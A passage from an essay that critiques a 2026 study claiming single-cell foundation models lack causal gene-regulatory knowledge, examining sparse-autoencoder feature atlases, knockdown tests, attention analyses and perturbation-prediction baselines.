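Unreliable features are acceptable in such uses because, once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the feature was inactive on half of the relevant headlines, the new labels can still include them. An auditor who draws a conclusion from a missing feature has nothing comparable to check.

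No list of dangerous abilities is complete, and an inventory may be the only one of these methods that gives any warning of abilities missing from the list. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve concepts people can already name. That may be true of an audit for a specific dangerous ability.

Finding a feature should change the estimate more than finding nothing. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding nothing when the network has the capability, and a 5% chance of finding a feature when it doesn't. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers a 50% estimate that the capability is present to 30%. Finding a feature has a ratio of 0.6/0.05, or 12, which raises the same estimate to 92%.

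## A test case: gene regulation in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are single-cell foundation models, large networks trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. In a March 2026 study, Kendiukhov concludes that they have learned a lot of organised biology but "minimal causal regulatory logic", and bases the negative part of that conclusion largely on the models' features.

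A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the number of copies shows how active the gene is. Geneformer takes as input a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT takes the genes and their activity levels. Both models learned by predicting parts of a cell's data from the rest. Biologists use them to identify cell types and to predict how a cell would respond to losing a gene.

A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of genes called its targets. Knowing a factor's targets is different from knowing which genes tend to be active together. If a factor activates genes A and B, their activity rises and falls together, but switching off A may leave B unchanged. A model trained on undisturbed cells could therefore predict B's activity from A's very well without learning what controls either gene.

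Biologists can test such links with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks the copying of a chosen gene. This lowers the gene's activity without cutting the DNA, and is called a knockdown. Comparing treated cells with untreated ones shows which other genes respond, although some respond only because an intermediate gene has changed.

### The atlas and the knockdown test

Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models. Each of Geneformer's 18 dictionaries had 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time. The dictionaries had 82,944 features in total, and only 419 were inactive in a large sample, so the resulting atlas's count of 82,525 mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size. About 52% of the features in the atlas were annotated, meaning that the 20 genes with the highest average activation for a feature overlapped significantly with an entry in one of five biological databases.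 The scGPT atlas has 24,527 features, 31% of them annotated.

At least some of these features affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov removed 50 annotated features from layer 11, one at a time. Removing the median feature changed predictions for the genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes.

The test of regulatory knowledge used K562 cells, a human leukaemia line in which other researchers had knocked down genes one by one. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of regulatory links. The test had three steps:

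1. Run Geneformer on 20 cells for each knockdown and record the strengths of the layer-11 features.
2. Find the features whose strengths differ clearly from those in untreated cells.
3. Check whether the top 20 genes of these features include more of the factor's known targets than chance would predict.

Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. But knockdowns of only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) changed a feature tied to the factor's known targets, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. To test whether the dictionary was responsible, Kendiukhov trained new dictionaries on a mixture of K562 cells and immune, kidney and lung cells.

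| Cells used to train the dictionary | Layer | Factors with a matching feature (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 |
| K562 and other tissues | 0 | 0 |
| K562 and other tissues | 5 | 4 |
| K562 and other tissues | 11 | 5 |
| K562 and other tissues | 17 | 1 |

Kendiukhov concluded from the small improvement that the limit lies in Geneformer's representations, not the SAE. The conclusion in the paper's title covers both models, but the knockdown test used only Geneformer.

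### An incomplete list of targets

The recognition premise depends on TRRUST, which contains only a fraction of the real regulatory links, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Suppose a factor controls 100 of 2,000 genes, but the database lists only ten of them. To be recognized, a feature then needs at least two listed targets among its top 20 genes, because a random set of 20 would include at least one about 10% of the time.

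A perfect feature, whose top 20 genes are all real targets, will fail the test about 36% of the time. On average, two of those genes will be in the database, but the feature fails if there is only one or none. If only half of a feature's top 20 genes are real targets, it will fail about 74% of the time. Regulation also varies between cell types, so some of the listed links may be inactive in K562.

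Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, using simulated cells whose regulatory network they knew completely. They trained a model based on scGPT's design to predict the effects of perturbations and traced its predictions back to individual genes. These traces identified direct targets in the true network modestly but significantly better than in randomly rewired networks.

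The researchers then used a reference covering only the six genes that changed most after each perturbation. With this partial reference, none of the measures from the model fitted the true network significantly better than the rewired ones. The measures could be used to identify genes that changed, but not to separate direct targets from the rest.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also scored the simulated changes in gene activity directly, as an upper bound on what the model could achieve. The knockdown test has no such upper bound. Kendiukhov could estimate one by checking, without using Geneformer, how many of the 48 factors show a clear change in their TRRUST targets in the 20 cells. If only a handful do, 3 out of 48 is a reasonable score. Without a positive control like this, we don't know how often the search misses, so we can't tell how much evidence its 45 failures provide.

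### One dictionary and one feature at a time

The recovery premise is also in doubt. Kendiukhov tried only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity. The dictionaries explained 77 to 85% of the variance in Geneformer's activations, leaving 18% unexplained at layer 11, the layer tested. If the frequency rule from language models applies here, a dictionary of 4,608 features would probably lack features for the targets of rarely active factors.

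A second dictionary might also have given different results. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, trained TopK SAEs on single-cell transformers and found that fewer than 5% of the features reappeared in another fit, using a strict matching threshold of cosine similarity above 0.9. They also found that random directions, with negative values set to zero, matched known pathways at least as often as the trained features did.

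Kendiukhov's annotation rate of 52% is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary found the units Geneformer uses. A comparison in AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model, was more favourable to SAEs. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports annotations for about 64% of SAE features, compared with about 34% of raw activations.

As for the form premise, the test examines features individually, so it could miss a factor whose targets are spread over several features, with too few among any one feature's top 20 genes to pass. Each knockdown changed only 2.54 features on average, so it would be easy to pool their top genes and repeat the test.

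### Five gained and three lost

The retraining control addresses one possible fault, a lack of variety in the cells used to train the dictionary. Five factors gained a matching feature, three lost theirs, and the other 40 had none in either dictionary. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as five to three would be

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = 2 \times \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.73.$$

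The result is thus compatible with no improvement, but the test could have detected only a very large improvement. With three losses, it would have taken 12 gains to bring this probability below 0.05.

Each of the eight factors had a match in only one of the two dictionaries. If all eight matches are real, the K562 dictionary missed at least five regulatory features and the mixed one missed at least three, so the search overlooks many features. If the matches are due to chance, the search may never have detected a regulatory feature, and nobody knows whether it could. In either case, the results don't show that the limit lies in Geneformer.

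Retraining also left the dictionary size, the sparsity, the target database and the number of knockdown cells unchanged. It replaced half of the K562 activations with activations from other tissues, so the dictionary may have lost some features specific to K562. The share of features with a transcription factor among their top genes fell from 64.5% to 60.5%. Kendiukhov counts this as evidence against blaming the dictionary, but Geneformer was the same both times, so the change in the dictionary caused the fall.

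### A relation between genes

Even a perfect dictionary might contain no feature for a regulatory link. Regulation is a relation between genes, and a network could store it in the weights that determine how one gene affects its predictions for another. A dictionary of activations does not list those weights, as the exclusive-or example showed.

The knockdown test gives Geneformer cells in which the targets have already changed, so the model doesn't have to predict the change. A feature might respond to it simply because those genes usually vary together, so even a high score would not have demonstrated causal knowledge. Conversely, a model that could predict the effect of a knockdown might have no feature that responds specifically to the result.

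### What attention adds

Attention is a natural place to look for relations between genes because it moves information from one gene's position to another's. Kendiukhov's atlas cites a companion study as independent support. The study's preprint, Kendiukhov (2026), is titled *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The version published in July omits the claim about attention from its title, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, and limits its negative claim to predicting the effects of perturbations.

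In the published study, Kendiukhov used the attention between a knocked-down gene and every other gene to predict which genes would change. Across 280 knockdowns in K562 cells, the AUC was 0.704, practically the same as for simple correlation (0.703). A classifier given only each gene's average activity, its variance and how often measurements failed to detect it scored 0.895. Adding the attention scores lowered its AUC by 0.0004.

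Kendiukhov also removed the 50 of 324 attention heads that best matched TRRUST, which lowered the AUC only from 0.704 to 0.701. Removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697, so the heads that seemed most "regulatory" were not especially important for this task.

Unlike the atlas, this study has positive controls. In simulated data with planted regulatory links, adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the method can detect strong links. On real data, Kendiukhov found that Geneformer's attention ranked known targets above other genes for all nine factors with enough listed targets. The average AUC was 0.65 in layer 13 and 0.67 in layer 17. Geneformer's attention therefore seems to contain some information about regulation that didn't help predict knockdown effects. This could be because changes are easiest to detect in highly variable genes, whether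 or not the factor controls them directly.

But even these scores may overstate how much the model encodes about specific links. In the transformers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the attention of single heads separated 715 known factor–target pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly all of this performance came from how much attention each gene gave or received overall, and the part specific to the pair was close to chance. TRRUST lists many links for some genes and few for others, so a method can score well by favoring genes with many links. Kendiukhov's test on nine factors compared targets within one factor at a time, which controls for how many links the factor has but not for how many each target has.

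### Predicting the effects of perturbations

Testing the models' predictions is more direct. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared very simple methods with five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep-learning models.

One test used K562 cells in which earlier experiments had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs of genes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half. The simple method just adds the two single effects. If $y_0$ is the activity of some gene in untreated cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after each single perturbation, the prediction for the pair is

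$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0.$$

If a gene has activity 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbation A and 7.5 after perturbation B, adding the two changes to the untreated level predicts 8.5 for both perturbations together. Every model had a substantially larger error than this additive method.

Another test used genes that were not perturbed in the training data, where knowledge of regulation should help most because a model can't copy the effects from examples. None of the deep-learning models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested consistently beat a linear model, or even the average over all the training perturbations. In the test on pairs, scGPT's predictions for most genes did not vary with the perturbation, whereas a model that used knowledge of regulation should predict different changes for different factors.

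The researchers also put scGPT's gene representations into their linear model. The resulting model beat the average but did not consistently beat one that used representations computed from the training data alone. The method that consistently did best used representations of perturbations learned from a separate set of perturbation experiments. This supports Kendiukhov's suggestion that models need perturbation data in training to learn what causes what.

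The evidence is weaker for Geneformer than for scGPT. Geneformer's developers did not design it for this task, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to add a linear decoder to turn its representations into predictions. They also used only four datasets, all from the kind of cell lines that Geneformer's developers had excluded from its original training. The atlas's knockdown test may have the same problem because it used K562 cells.

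### Replies and later results

Other groups got similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. In *Systema* (2025), simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other methods on ten datasets.

The main objection is that a method can score well without knowing which gene was the target, because many perturbations shift cells in similar ways and the method can predict that shared shift. In 2025 slides for EMBL, a European research laboratory, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber discuss how such systematic differences inflate one common score. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues argue that the negative results come largely from the metrics.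 They propose using metrics that clearly separate positive from negative controls.

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, had similar trouble. According to a participant's account, *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, some leading teams gave their models names that referred to hacking the leaderboard. The participant's simple method, which used average gene activity for each perturbation, came 38th of more than 1,200 entries and first on one measure.

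The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open. In 2026, *scDEBART* again reported that current models struggle to beat simple statistics, and attributed this to training on noisy activity levels instead of changes in activity. Miller and colleagues' reply weakens the claim that deep-learning models have learned nothing about perturbations. But a model could beat an uninformative baseline by recognising broad types of response without knowing any factor's targets.

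### What the models may use instead

Zhang and colleagues give a positive account of how such models can do their training task. They approximated a transformer's prediction for a hidden gene $g$ in cell $c$ by

$$\hat{y}_{cg} = \mu_g + b_g + \sum_{k=1}^{3} v_{gk}\,u_{ck}.$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the gene's average in that group of donors, $b_g$ is a fixed correction for the gene, and $u_{c1}$, $u_{c2}$ and $u_{c3}$ are three numbers that describe the whole cell. The weights $v_{gk}$ determine how each gene depends on them.

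In a transformer the researchers trained themselves, this formula reproduced 80% of what the model's predictions added to the averages. The most important of the three numbers closely tracked sequencing depth, which they measured by the number of genes detected in the cell. Cell type accounted for much of the rest. The formula also described scGPT fairly well, though cell type mattered more than depth in that model.

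A model can therefore predict hidden genes quite well without learning which factor controls them, much as the transformer in the orbit experiment predicted positions without learning Newton's law. Identifying what the model uses instead is better evidence that it lacks regulatory information than a missing feature is. Weak regulatory information could still be present in the part that the formula doesn't explain.

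Poor predictions don't rule out such information either. Early in training their simulated-cell model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues could already trace a signal about regulation from the perturbation input, while the model's predictions fitted the network no better than those of untrained models. This shows that information can appear inside a model before it improves the output, though this model had trained on perturbed cells, so the result may not carry over to Geneformer.

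Kendiukhov's conclusion therefore rests mainly on behavioural evidence, which supports only a narrower version of it. Models trained on undisturbed cells seem to make little use of causal regulatory knowledge when predicting perturbations, even after fine-tuning, and the evidence for this is stronger for scGPT than for Geneformer. The models may still hold such knowledge without using it, and the 3 matches out of 48 are only weak evidence on that question.
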